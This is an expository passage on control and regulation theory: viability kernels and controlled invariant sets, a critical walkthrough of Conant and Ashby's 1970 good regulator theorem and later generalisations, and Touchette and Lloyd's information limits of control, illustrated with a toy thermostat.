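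The kernel helps to explain why an agent fails. The thermostat that switches off at 23 degrees is not a good regulator, but the kernel contains all four temperatures, so a better thermostat could succeed in the same room. With two-degree draughts, even the designer's version of the procedure removes all four temperatures, so no thermostat could guarantee that the room stays in range. Accepting a lower minimum temperature would not help, because with a draught at every step the room would keep cooling even if the heater were always on. The designer has to change the room, for example by sealing the window.

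This kernel belongs to viability theory, a field that began in 1976. According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), the field started as a mathematical translation of the title of biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a rule that allows a system several possible futures, and necessity became constraints that the system must satisfy at every moment. A state is in the viability kernel if at least one of its possible futures satisfies the constraints forever, and in the invariance kernel if all its possible futures do. When each state has only one future, as in a system with a given agent and no disturbances, the two kernels are the same set, which is the largest regulating set.

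Aubin and colleagues also define a regulation map, which lists the actions that keep the system in the kernel from each state. For the toy room, the map lists only heating at 19 degrees, only cooling at 22, and both at 20 and 21. If one-degree draughts are possible, heating becomes the only listed action at 20 too. The original thermostat then takes a listed action at every temperature, if its heater starts in the right position.

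Control engineers had studied the designer's problem before viability theory began. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) considered a system with disturbances and a controller that knows the current state. He called a region infinitely reachable if the controller can keep the system in it forever from at least one starting state, whatever the disturbances, and strongly reachable if the controller can do so from every state in the region. He proved that a region is infinitely reachable exactly when it contains a strongly reachable set, and that it then contains a largest such set. This is the designer's version of the existence criterion for regulating sets. He also proved that if a rule that varies with time can keep the system in the region, so can a rule that depends only on the current state.

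An agent that doesn't know the current state may be unable to keep the system good even when the kernel is non-empty. In the room with one-degree draughts, a designer with a thermometer can keep the temperature in range from all four starting temperatures, but an agent with no working sensor cannot guarantee this from any of them.

Bertsekas found that the removal procedure can go wrong when a designer has infinitely many options. Suppose a heater burns one litre of fuel at each step, and the room becomes too cold when the fuel runs out. Before the first step, the designer can fill the tank with any whole number of litres, but nobody can refill it later. The first round removes the state with an empty tank, the second removes the state with one litre, and so on for every amount of fuel. The procedure never removes the initial state, before the designer has filled the tank, because larger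 amounts still remain after every round. Yet no amount of fuel lasts forever, so the initial state doesn't belong to the kernel. Bertsekas explained that from a state like this, a controller can keep the system in the region for any number of steps chosen in advance, but not for all time.

Bertsekas's remedy was a condition called compactness. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its own edges. For each n, he considered the set of state-action pairs that allow the controller to keep the system in the region for n steps. If these sets are non-empty and compact from some n onwards, the states that survive every round are exactly those from which the controller can succeed forever. The fuel example violates the condition because the tank has no upper limit on its size. If there are finitely many states and actions, the condition holds and the procedure ends after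 finitely many rounds. The condition isn't needed when we test a given agent, because the agent has no choice of actions.

Later work in control theory calls a set controlled invariant if every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys this research, in which forward-closed sets are called positively invariant. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets* (2016) lists three names for the largest set in which a controller can keep the system despite disturbances: Bertsekas's infinite reachable set, Aubin's discriminating kernel and Blanchini's maximal robust controlled invariant set. The table compares the main concepts.

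| Set | A state belongs to it if | Result for the toy room |
|---|---|---|
| Largest regulating set | its only future stays in G | 6 of 8 states |
| Invariance kernel | every possible future stays in G | 5 of 8 states with one-degree draughts |
| Viability kernel | some choice of actions keeps the system in G | all 4 temperatures |
| Maximal robust controlled invariant set | some rule for choosing actions keeps the system in G whatever the disturbances | all 4 temperatures with one-degree draughts, none with two-degree draughts |

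### Computing these sets for larger systems

The procedure is simple, but the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. If a computer divides each variable into 1,000 values, three variables give a billion combinations and five give a million billion. Aubin and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the tables become very large with more than four or five variables.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster method for systems that have a certain kind of order. One example is a car's cruise control, which has three variables: the distance to the car ahead, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead. Any safe state would still be safe with a greater distance, a lower speed for the car itself or a higher speed for the car ahead. For each combination of values of two variables,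 the computer therefore needs to store only the limit of the third. With 1,000 values for each variable, that means a million numbers instead of a billion. In each round, the computer finds every new limit by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it, and it can do this for all the combinations at once.

Sonmez and colleagues proved that their method gives the same set as the ordinary removal procedure, even with disturbances. Their method took less than 50 milliseconds for a billion combinations and less than two minutes for 100 trillion. This is fast enough to recalculate the safe set while a machine is operating, for example when conditions change. But the method doesn't apply to systems like the toy room, whose good set lacks the necessary order because temperatures can be too low as well as too high.

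When a system's variables are continuous, each cell of a computer's grid stands for infinitely many states, which can cause errors. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), existing methods for computing viability kernels may classify unsafe states as safe. Sonmez and colleagues avoid this by overestimating the range of states that could follow from each cell, though this may exclude some safe states. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) divide the states into small boxes and sort the boxes into those certainly inside the largest controlled invariant set, those certainly outside it and those still undecided. Using smaller boxes can reduce the undecided region.

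### What the definition leaves out

A good regulator may succeed from only a tiny part of G. In the system with the update map 5x(1 − x), the single number 0.8 is a regulating set, but the system eventually leaves the good set from some starting values arbitrarily close to 0.8. The 2025 definition doesn't require the system to start in a regulating set, or even to be likely to. Judging how useful an agent is in practice therefore requires comparing the largest regulating set with the states in which the system might start.

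The definition also doesn't require the system to return after something pushes it out of a regulating set. From (on, 22), the toy thermostat does return to its cycle after one step outside G, but it would count as a good regulator even if it didn't. A designer can ask for more than the definition does. For linear systems that a controller can stabilise, Bertsekas showed how to find a rule that keeps the system within an ellipsoidal region despite limited disturbances, if the controller's actions are allowed a wide enough range. Without disturbances, the same rule brings the system towards a fixed point.

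But requiring a system to settle at a fixed point would exclude some good regulators. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on robot control, distinguishes between states from which a system can approach an equilibrium and states from which it can only satisfy its constraints forever. The toy thermostat has no equilibrium, since the temperature changes at every step, but it keeps the room in range indefinitely.

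The definition also treats success as all or nothing. Small and large deviations count equally, as Bertsekas remarked about his own version of the problem. The thermostat that lets the room reach 23 degrees once every eight steps fails, just as the reversed thermostat that lets the temperature rise or fall without limit does.

An agent can also pass without contributing anything. Suppose a deep cellar stays at 20 degrees whether its heater is on or off. Any thermostat in that cellar, including the reversed one, is a good regulator of its temperature. To see how much an agent contributes, an observer could replace it with another and repeat the procedure. In the toy room, there is no regulating set when the heater is always off, so the thermostat does contribute something there. The definition does not include this comparison.

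If an observer counts more states as good, a good regulator remains good, because any regulating set for G is also a regulating set for a larger good set. If G contains every combined state, then the set of all combined states is a regulating set, and every agent is a good regulator, whatever it does. A theorem about all good regulators in this sense must be true of these agents too.

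## Conant and Ashby's theorem of 1970

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a single act of regulation, in which something disturbs a system, a regulator responds and an outcome follows. They did not define regulation as staying within a set of states forever. They gave more than one definition of success, the first of which requires a good outcome whatever the disturbance. The definition they used in the proof requires outcomes to be as predictable as possible, but not necessarily good.

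### The parts of an act of regulation

The setup comes from a book that Gerd Sommerhoff published in 1950. It has five sets, which Conant and Ashby illustrated with an airport:

- D, the disturbances, such as snow, changes in demand and mechanical emergencies;
- S, the events in the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks;
- R, the events in the regulator, which here is the control tower;
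- Z, all the possible outcomes, good and bad;
- G, the good outcomes, which are a subset of Z.

Virgo and colleagues use some of these letters differently. Their S is the set of sensor values, their R is a regulating set, and their G contains states of the combined system rather than outcomes.

Another example in the 1970 paper is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. D includes the angle of the bird's flight, the hunter's posture at that moment, the wind and the light. R consists of the variables in the hunter's brain, and S consists of everything else that affects the motion of the bird and the gun. G is the set of events in which the shot hits the bird.

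Let s(d) be the event that a disturbance d causes in the system, r(d) the regulator's response to d, and z(r, s) the outcome that r and s produce together. By the first definition, the regulator is good if

z(r(d), s(d)) is in G for every d in D.

The hunter therefore has to hit the bird from every angle, in every posture and in every wind that D contains. Conant and Ashby added a condition to ensure that the regulator has exactly one response to each disturbance. Without this condition, a regulator with no responses would qualify, just as every agent would satisfy the 2025 definition if a regulating set could be empty.

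This definition does not require the sets to contain numbers or the functions to be linear or continuous. The variables can also depend on earlier events, so the definition covers a regulator with memory if an observer chooses the sets suitably.

### Control by error and control by cause

Information about a disturbance can reach a regulator directly, or only after the disturbance has affected the system. Conant and Ashby called regulation by the direct route cause-controlled. A cow uses this route when it produces heat before its blood has cooled. A simple thermostat is error-controlled, because it responds only after the temperature has changed.

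The distinction comes from Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), which described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of their inputs. A thermostat, for example, responds to cold that has already arrived, which helps partly because one cold hour tends to follow another. Cause-controlled regulators avoid some limitations of error control, but their success depends on their channel capacity, the rate at which they can transmit information.

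In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby call error control primitive and inferior because it can't reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. If the temperature of a room never varied, a regulator that sensed only that temperature would receive no information about the weather and could not respond to it, so some variation has to remain. A cause-controlled regulator can in principle cancel every disturbance exactly. Conant and Ashby focused mainly on this type in the rest of the paper, though they thought much of their argument applied to both.

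### From good outcomes to low entropy

Before the proof, Conant and Ashby considered two other measures of success. One is the root-mean-square size of the outcomes on a numerical scale, which is small if the outcomes stay close to zero. The other is the entropy H(Z), which is small if the outcomes are predictable. They noted that the two measures tend to agree for numerical outcomes, though one can construct exceptions. They then defined successful regulation as making H(Z) as small as possible, and the proof does not use the set G of good outcomes.

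A regulator can meet this standard and still be as useless as the heating system that held a bedroom at 5 °C, for example by reliably heating the room to 350 °F (about 177 °C). In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani reports a possible defence that a reviewer suggested. Conant and Ashby may have thought that confining the outcomes to a narrow range is the hard part of regulation, and that where the range lies is a matter of choice. This is plausible for a thermostat with a dial, since whoever can hold a room at 350 °F can probably turn the dial down. It is less plausible when bad outcomes are easier to make predictable than good ones, as with a gardener who never waters the plants, so that they reliably die.

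An optimal regulator only has to make H(Z) as low as possible in its situation, so its outcomes can still vary a great deal if the situation is difficult.

### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby found "model" much harder to define than "regulation". Their first example was a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which reduces all three dimensions to about a hundredth of their size. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights relative to the horizontal distances. A Mercator map distorts shapes, and a map of an underground railway may be accurate only about which stations connect. Moving models also vary in how closely they match the original. An electric current through a network of conductors can closely match the flow of water under Arizona, while a toy sailing boat doesn't behave in proportion to a real one. Conant and Ashby could find no natural point in these series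 at which things stop being models.

Conant and Ashby could not take a single definition of "model" from mathematics, because the word "isomorphism", which they traced to group theory, had acquired many meanings elsewhere. They listed several ways in which one machine can correspond to another and chose a simple one. In their theorem, the regulator is a model of the system if its actions are a function h of the system's events, so that it takes the action h(s) whenever the event s occurs.

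This h takes an event to the action that accompanies it, not to the next state, so it is not an update map. It is also weaker than a homomorphism between systems that change over time, because the theorem includes no next states whose order h could preserve.

### The theorem and an example

The theorem states that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator of a system are a function h of the system's events. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator in the same situation gives a lower H(Z). "Simplest" means having no unnecessary randomness, which Thobani makes precise by requiring that H(R | S) be as small as possible among the optimal regulators. H(R | S) is the average entropy of the action given the system's event, and is zero if the event always determines the action.

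Suppose the system has two equally likely events, a and b, and the regulator has three possible actions. The table shows the outcome of each combination.

| Action | Outcome under a | Outcome under b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y |
| 2 | w | x |
| 3 | x | z |

A regulator that always takes action 1 gives x half the time and y half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. One that takes action 1 under a and action 2 under b always gives x, so the entropy is 0 bits. Taking action 3 under a and action 2 under b has the same result.

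Another regulator could choose between actions 1 and 3 by tossing a coin under a, and take action 2 under b. The outcome is still always x, so this regulator is optimal too. But its action is not a function of the system's event, because a can lead to either 1 or 3. Its H(R | S) is half a bit, since there is one bit of uncertainty under a and none under b. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't one of the simplest optimal regulators.

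Conant and Ashby pointed out that a designer who wants the best regulator only has to search the functions from S to R. Here there are nine, because each of the two events can lead to any of three actions. Two give 0 bits and the other seven give 1 bit. Without the theorem, a designer might also have to consider the infinitely many ways of choosing actions at random.

### The proof

The proof takes as given the function z(r, s) and the probability p(s) of each event in the system. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities p(r | s), which specify how often it takes each action under each event. All three together determine the probability p(z) of every outcome, and therefore H(Z).

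The first four steps prove the lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator takes under a given event lead to the same outcome.

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ under the same event s, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Label them so that p(z₁) is at least as large as p(z₂).
2. Change the regulator so that, under s, it takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ less often by the same amount. This moves a small probability Δ from z₂ to z₁ and leaves the other outcomes as they were.
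3. The entropy falls, because the two probabilities have become more unequal. As Δ grows, H(Z) changes at the rate log₂[(p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ)], which is negative because the fraction is less than 1.
4. The new regulator therefore has a lower entropy than one that was supposed to be optimal. This is a contradiction, so r₁ and r₂ must lead to the same outcome.
5. For each event, choose one of the actions that the optimal regulator takes and make the regulator take it every time. By the lemma, the outcome under each event is the same as before, so H(Z) hasn't changed. The regulator now takes exactly one action under each event, so its actions are a function h of S.

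For example, suppose the regulator takes actions 1 and 2 equally often under a, and always takes action 2 under b. The outcome is x with probability 3/4 and w with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Shifting a probability of 1/8 from w to x lowers the entropy to about 0.54 bits, and shifting the rest lowers it to zero. Only the fifth step removes the coin toss between actions 1 and 3, because both actions give x and there is no probability to shift.

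Conant and Ashby simplified the argument by assuming that all optimal regulators give the same distribution of outcomes. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, considers this assumption unnecessary. The steps above support this view, since they start from one optimal regulator and don't require comparing it with another.

They also assumed that the probabilities of the system's events are constant, but said that the theorem still applies if the probabilities change slowly, over any period in which they hardly change. If the best function h changes from one period to the next, the regulator has to be a model that changes with time.

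### Does the proof support the title?

The proof is short and correct, but it establishes much less than "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper in 2016 and got stuck, because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state its assumptions and conclusion. He instead wrote down his guess at the core of the theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematical paper.

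The word "every" in the title is wrong even by the paper's own definitions, since the regulator that tosses a coin is as successful as any other but is not a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this in their first comment on the theorem and called all such regulators unnecessarily complex. The theorem also doesn't apply to regulators that are good but not optimal, which probably include most thermostats and animals.

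The regulator with the least randomness is also not obviously the simplest. Thobani points out that a regulator whose actions follow the system's events exactly may take more work to design than one that contains some noise. For example, an engineer might have to add shielding or better parts to make a circuit respond identically every time. If the noise doesn't affect the outcome, the noisy circuit is simpler to build.

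The word "model" is more of a problem, because the theorem counts any function from S to R as a model. Suppose we add to the example a fourth action that gives x under both a and b. A regulator that always takes action 4 is optimal and contains no randomness. Its actions are a constant function of the system's events, so it is a model by the theorem's definition, even though nobody could learn anything about the system by watching the regulator. Thobani develops this objection in detail. The abstract of the 1970 paper makes a stronger claim, that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system. That would require a different action for every event, which the proof doesn't show.

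Wentworth also objects to the opposite case. A regulator that receives s and passes it on as its action counts as a model, however complex the system is. That action contains all the information in s, but the regulator hasn't had to work anything out, because s was its input.

Wentworth's other main criticism concerns what the regulator has access to. In the original setup, the regulator responds to disturbances. In the proof, its behaviour is p(r | s), as though its input were the system's event s itself. Wentworth says that the two problems are not equivalent and that Conant and Ashby don't mention the change. He also shows that the proof still works if the regulator's input is some other variable from which s can be reconstructed exactly, and he thinks this is what they intended. This fits their diagram for cause control, in which each disturbance d causes a single event s(d), so complete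 information about d is enough to reconstruct s.

Many regulators have incomplete information. A hunter, for example, can't feel the wind where the bird is. Harwood describes a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator receives only the first five. The 1970 theorem doesn't cover this regulator, because the regulator can't respond differently to two strings that differ only in the last five bits. He adds that the theorem assumes that chance plays no part in how r and s produce the outcome. He and Wentworth both proved later versions without these restrictions.

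With an imperfect sensor, minimising entropy can even be the wrong thing to do. The table compares two regulators in the example with three actions, now with a sensor that shows whether a or b has occurred but is wrong a quarter of the time.

| Rule | Probability of x | Other outcomes | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take action 1 if the sensor shows a, and action 2 if it shows b | 3/4 | w and y, 1/8 each | about 1.06 bits |
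| Ignore the sensor and always take action 1 | 1/2 | y, 1/2 | 1 bit |

No rule brings the entropy of the outcomes below 1 bit here, so the regulator that ignores its sensor is optimal. But if x is the only good outcome, that regulator is clearly the worse of the two.

Conant and Ashby also claimed that the theorem holds for error control, in which the regulator gets its information through S. The conclusion is then nearly trivial, because if S is the regulator's input, the actions of any deterministic regulator are a function of S, whether or not it is optimal. They recognised part of this, and said that the modelling is stronger under cause control because the regulator and the system then respond to the same disturbance.

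Even where the theorem applies, it describes only what a regulator does. According to Wentworth, it shows that a regulator of the right kind is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's event and then uses the reconstruction to choose an action. An equivalent regulator need not contain that reconstruction. Harwood makes the same point by calling the theorem behavioural rather than structural. For example, an engineer could build the best regulator for the events a and b as a single switch that a pushes one way and b the other. Under the theorem, this switch would be the same regulator as a computer that simulates the whole system before choosing between actions 1 and 2.

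### What the authors concluded about design and the brain

Conant and Ashby argued that anyone who successfully regulates a complex system must have built a sufficiently similar model of it, either deliberately or by gradually improving the regulator. The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It implies that a designer should look for a good function from events to actions, and the designer can find one by trial and error, as with the nine functions in the example. A model of the system isn't required, though it may make the search much faster when there are billions of functions.

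Conant and Ashby made even bolder claims about the brain. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" that would predict what a brain must do, and they compared this with the history of the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but engineers now knew what a pump ought to do and could measure how efficiently the heart did it. In the same way, scientists could now measure how efficiently a brain models its environment.

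To apply the theorem to a brain, one would have to show that the brain minimises the entropy of some outcome, has complete information about the relevant events and responds without unnecessary randomness. None of this is likely to be exactly true of an animal. If it were, it would follow that the brain's responses are a function of events in the environment, which is also true of a simple reflex. An experimenter would not learn from this what to look for in the brain. Conant and Ashby also write in the abstract that the brain must form models "in learning", but the theorem concerns only the behaviour of a regulator that is already optimal and includes no process of learning.

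Later researchers have nevertheless cited the theorem for much stronger claims. Thobani gives the example of the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors, who used it in 2013 as proof that the brain needs internal models. They meant representations that an animal can use to form expectations and simulate possible futures, which it could not do with a constant function from S to R.

### Comparison with the 2025 definition

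Both definitions in the 1970 paper leave out what happens after the outcome. A commenter on Harwood's article objected that regulation means keeping something near constant over time, and that the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary room thermostat because it senses the temperature it controls. Harwood replied that one could imagine the same act repeating at every step, provided the system has no memory of earlier outcomes. But a room does have such a memory, since the temperature at the end of one step is the temperature at the start of the next.

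The toy room shows how much this matters. Suppose that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees with equal probability. Let S be the present temperature, R the heater setting and Z the temperature one step later. The good temperatures are again those from 19 to 22. There are four functions from S to R:

| Rule | Next temperature from 20 | Next temperature from 21 | H(Z) | If the rule continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
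| Toy thermostat (on at 20, off at 21) | 21 | 20 | 1 bit | the room alternates between 20 and 21 |
| Reversed thermostat (off at 20, on at 21) | 19 | 22 | 1 bit | the room becomes ever colder or ever hotter |
| Always on | 21 | 22 | 1 bit | the room becomes ever hotter |
| Always off | 19 | 20 | 1 bit | the room becomes ever colder |

No regulator can give less than 1 bit, because the temperature always changes by one degree. It becomes odd if the room was at 20 and even if the room was at 21, so the two cases can never have the same outcome. All four rules are therefore optimal. They contain no randomness, so they are also simplest optimal regulators, and each is a "model" of the room. Their distributions of outcomes differ, so the assumption of a single optimal distribution fails here.

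The first definition in the 1970 paper doesn't distinguish between the four rules either. Under each rule, the temperature is between 19 and 22 after one step, whatever the starting temperature, so the outcome is always in G. Only the toy thermostat is a good regulator under the definition of Virgo and colleagues, because only its rule can keep the room within the range forever. Their definition restores the set of good states that the 1970 proof had dropped, and requires the system to remain in that set at every later step.

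In another respect, the 2025 definition is weaker than the first definition of 1970, which requires a good outcome for every disturbance in D. If D includes wind, a hunter who hits the bird only in still air does not meet this requirement. Under the 2025 definition, an agent needs only one starting state from which the combined system never leaves the good set, and this may be a state after which the wind never blows.

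Restoring G would not by itself have improved the 1970 theorem. Suppose a regulator always produces an outcome in G but chooses some of its actions at random. For each event in the system, we can pick one of the actions the regulator might take and make it take that action every time. The outcomes are still in G, and the actions are now a function of S. This gives the old conclusion without entropy or the lemma, but "model" still means only a function, and a constant function still counts as one. Virgo and colleagues therefore changed the meanings of both "model" and "good regulator".

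## Later theorems about optimal decisions, information and compression

Virgo and colleagues define success as staying within a good set forever. Most other researchers who tried to repair or replace the 1970 theorem kept its assumption that regulation can be more or less successful. They measured success by expected utility, by how predictable or compressible the outcomes are, or by how reliably an agent reaches its goals. They used a different meaning of "model" with each measure, and few of the resulting theorems imply much about an agent that merely stays in a good set.

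### Expected utility instead of entropy

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth gives the regulator data X, such as a sensor reading, instead of direct access to the event S in the system, so the regulator may be uncertain about S. The regulator takes an action R, which together with S determines the probability of each outcome. Every outcome has a utility, a number that measures how desirable it is. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator has a higher expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability.

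After the reading x, an optimal regulator takes an action r that maximises

Σ P(s | x) U(r, s),

where the sum runs over the events s, and U(r, s) is the expected utility of r when the event is s. The reading appears in this formula only through P(s | x), the Bayesian posterior. Two readings that lead to the same posterior therefore present the regulator with the same problem, and the same actions are best after both. If two actions tie for best, the regulator could take one after the first reading and the other after the second, but Wentworth excludes this as unnecessary complexity, just as Conant and Ashby excluded the coin toss. The action of the simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the posterior.

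Using utility avoids the problem with the imperfect sensor, which showed whether a or b had occurred but was wrong a quarter of the time. The regulator with the lowest entropy ignored that sensor. If the one good outcome has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, following the sensor gives an expected utility of 3/4, while ignoring it gives only 1/2.

This result still uses "model" in a weak sense. Like the 1970 theorem, it describes only what the regulator does, and the regulator need not calculate the posterior.

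### When a regulator has to remember

Wentworth's main theorem concerns what a regulator must have inside it. The regulator receives the data X, stores something about X in a memory M, and loses the rest. Later it receives further information Y, which determines the decision problem it faces, and it has to choose its action from M and Y alone. The theorem has four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
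- information arrives at two different times, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it acts;
- memory is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow;
- Y can pose enough different problems. Whenever two values of X lead to different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best actions differ.

Under these conditions, the memory takes exactly one value for each possible posterior. The proof compares two readings, x₁ and x₂. A plan specifies an action for every value of Y, and Wentworth assumes for simplicity that only one plan is optimal after each reading.

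Suppose the readings x₁ and x₂ lead to the same posterior. The regulator then faces the same choices with the same probabilities, whatever Y turns out to be, so the same plan is best after either reading. A memory that distinguished them would hold information the regulator doesn't need. The smallest adequate memory therefore has the same content for both.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ lead to different posteriors. Then for some value of Y, the best action after x₁ isn't the best action after x₂. If the memory had the same content in both cases, the regulator would take the same action for that Y and be wrong in one of them. An optimal regulator's memory must therefore have different contents after x₁ and x₂.

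For example, the draughty window used earlier to illustrate Bayes' theorem has a 20 per cent probability of being open before the sensor reports, about 69 per cent after a signal and about 3 per cent after no signal. Suppose the sensor reports in the morning, and in the evening the regulator learns the weather forecast and decides whether to send someone to check the window. Sending someone costs 1. Leaving an open window open overnight costs more on colder nights. The regulator should send someone if that night's cost, multiplied by the probability that the window is open, is greater than 1.

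| Forecast | Cost of a window left open | Send someone if the probability exceeds | Best action after a signal | Best action after no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.2 | 83% | do nothing | do nothing |
| Cold | 2 | 50% | send someone | do nothing |
| Hard frost | 50 | 2% | send someone | send someone |

If every night were either mild or frosty, the regulator could ignore the sensor and leave its memory empty. Once cold nights are possible, it has to remember whether there was a signal, so the memory needs two possible contents. Two are enough even if the sensor gives more detail. For example, if the sensor's lamp is red or green at random, there are four possible readings but still only two posteriors. The smallest adequate memory therefore discards the colour, which makes M more like a model of the window than a recording of the sensor.

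The theorem's claim that M stores "exactly the posterior" needs some care, though. The memory in the example could hold just the labels 0 and 1, which don't indicate 69 per cent or 3 per cent. A poorer sensor might give posteriors of 60 per cent and 10 per cent, but the best action on each kind of night would not change. The same regulator would therefore be optimal with either sensor, and taking it apart would not reveal which posteriors it was using. To distinguish 69 per cent from 60, the regulator would have to face a night on which the threshold lay between them.

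The theorem also depends on exact optimality. On a cold night, remembering the signal reduces the expected cost from 0.40 to 0.30. If only one night in a thousand is cold, the memory lowers the expected cost by 0.0001 per night on average, so a sensible designer might leave it out. The theorem still requires the memory, because a regulator without it is slightly worse than optimal.

If staying in G forever has a utility of 1 and leaving it has a utility of 0, an agent that starts in a regulating set is optimal. But a thermostat faces the same problem every day, so its task may not be varied enough for the theorem. The 2025 definition doesn't limit an agent's memory either, so a thermostat that also recorded every past temperature would still be a good regulator, although it would store far more than it needed.

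### Minimum entropy with imperfect knowledge

Wentworth was unsure whether his result about posteriors would also hold for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility separately for each reading, but entropy depends on the distribution of outcomes across all readings. Suppose two readings are equally likely, and one always leads to one outcome while the other always leads to a different one. The outcome is certain once the reading is known, but the overall entropy is 1 bit. The best action after one reading can therefore depend on what the regulator does after the others.

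Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold. In his version, the regulator sees only X, and chance may affect both the system and the outcome. The proof is as follows:

1. Suppose that after some reading the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and action r₂ otherwise. Leave its behaviour after all other readings unchanged.
2. Let D₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ after this reading, and D₂ the distribution if it always took r₂. The actual distribution is a mixture of D₁ and D₂ with weights q and 1 − q.
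3. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. If D₁ and D₂ differ, always taking one of the two actions therefore gives less entropy than choosing at random.
4. If D₁ and D₂ are the same, the random choice makes no difference, and the simplest regulator doesn't include it.

The imperfect sensor illustrates the third step. Suppose the regulator always takes action 1 when the sensor shows a. If it also takes action 1 when the sensor shows b, the entropy is 1 bit. If it takes action 2 instead, the entropy is about 1.06 bits. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two actions when the sensor shows b, the entropy is about 1.20 bits, which is worse than either fixed choice.

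The same reasoning applies to two readings with the same posterior. Taking r₁ after one and r₂ after the other has the same effect on the outcomes as choosing between r₁ and r₂ at random after a single reading. Using different actions therefore either raises the entropy or makes no difference, so the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action after both readings.

This settles the mathematical question, but "model" has the same weak meaning as in Wentworth's result without memory. Harwood accepts that a regulator can qualify even if it takes the same action after every reading, as the one that ignores its sensor does. An agent that stays in a good set generally doesn't meet the assumptions, because its outcomes can vary freely within that set.

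### How much information a fall in entropy requires

A theorem about a bound can apply to regulators that are not optimal. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how much a controller must know about a system to reduce its entropy by a given amount. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. A blind, or open-loop, controller chooses C without any information about X.

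The mutual information between X and C is

I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C),

where H(X | C) is the average entropy of X once the action is known. It measures how much an observer could learn about the state from the action, and it is zero for a blind controller. The theorem states that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller can achieve. Each additional bit of reduction therefore requires at least one bit of information.

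In their simplest example, the system is a single bit, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a blind controller can't reduce the entropy, so B is 0. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 to 0, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0 and uses one bit of information. If its sensor is right only nine times in ten, the final bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The reduction of about 0.53 bits equals the mutual information between the original bit and the action.

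The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind ones, an idea that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain in more detail. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions it does what a blind controller that always takes c would do, but the system starts from the distribution of X given c. The entropy can't fall by more than B from that starting point. Averaging over the actions gives

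H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ B.

Adding I(X; C) to both sides turns the left side into H(X) − H(X′ | C). Knowing the action can't increase the average entropy of X′, so the left side is at least H(X) − H(X′), and the theorem follows.

The proof works only if B is the largest entropy reduction a blind controller can achieve from any possible starting distribution. Suppose a system has 32 states. If the controller names the current state, the system moves to a fixed state, and otherwise it jumps at random to one of the other 31. If two starting states are equally likely, a controller that sees the state reduces the entropy by 1 bit using 1 bit of information. The best blind controller guesses one of the two, and the entropy rises by about 2.5 bits. If B were the best blind result from this starting distribution alone, the theorem would limit the reduction to about −1.5 bits, but the controller that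 sees the state achieves 1 bit. From a known starting state, a blind controller can always name the right state and leave the entropy at zero, so the true B is at least 0.

In the toy thermostat example, the bound requires the regulator to have information about the temperature only while it is reducing the entropy. Suppose the room is at 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and the heater is on at 20 or below and off otherwise. After one step the room is at 20 or 21 with equal probability, so the entropy of the temperature falls from 1.92 bits to 1 bit. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy at all, since heating or cooling moves every temperature by the same amount. The heater setting must therefore carry at least 0.92 bits of information about the temperature, and it carries 1 bit. From then on the room alternates between 20 and 21 degrees and the entropy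 stays at 1 bit, so the bound no longer requires any information, although the thermostat works as well as before.

An agent needs information to stay within a region if every available action drives nearby states apart. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to chaotic systems of this kind, for which B is negative. If each action doubles the width of the interval in which the state may lie, a controller needs at least one bit per step just to stop the interval from growing. But an agent can also be a good regulator by staying in a single state, and then there is no uncertainty to control.

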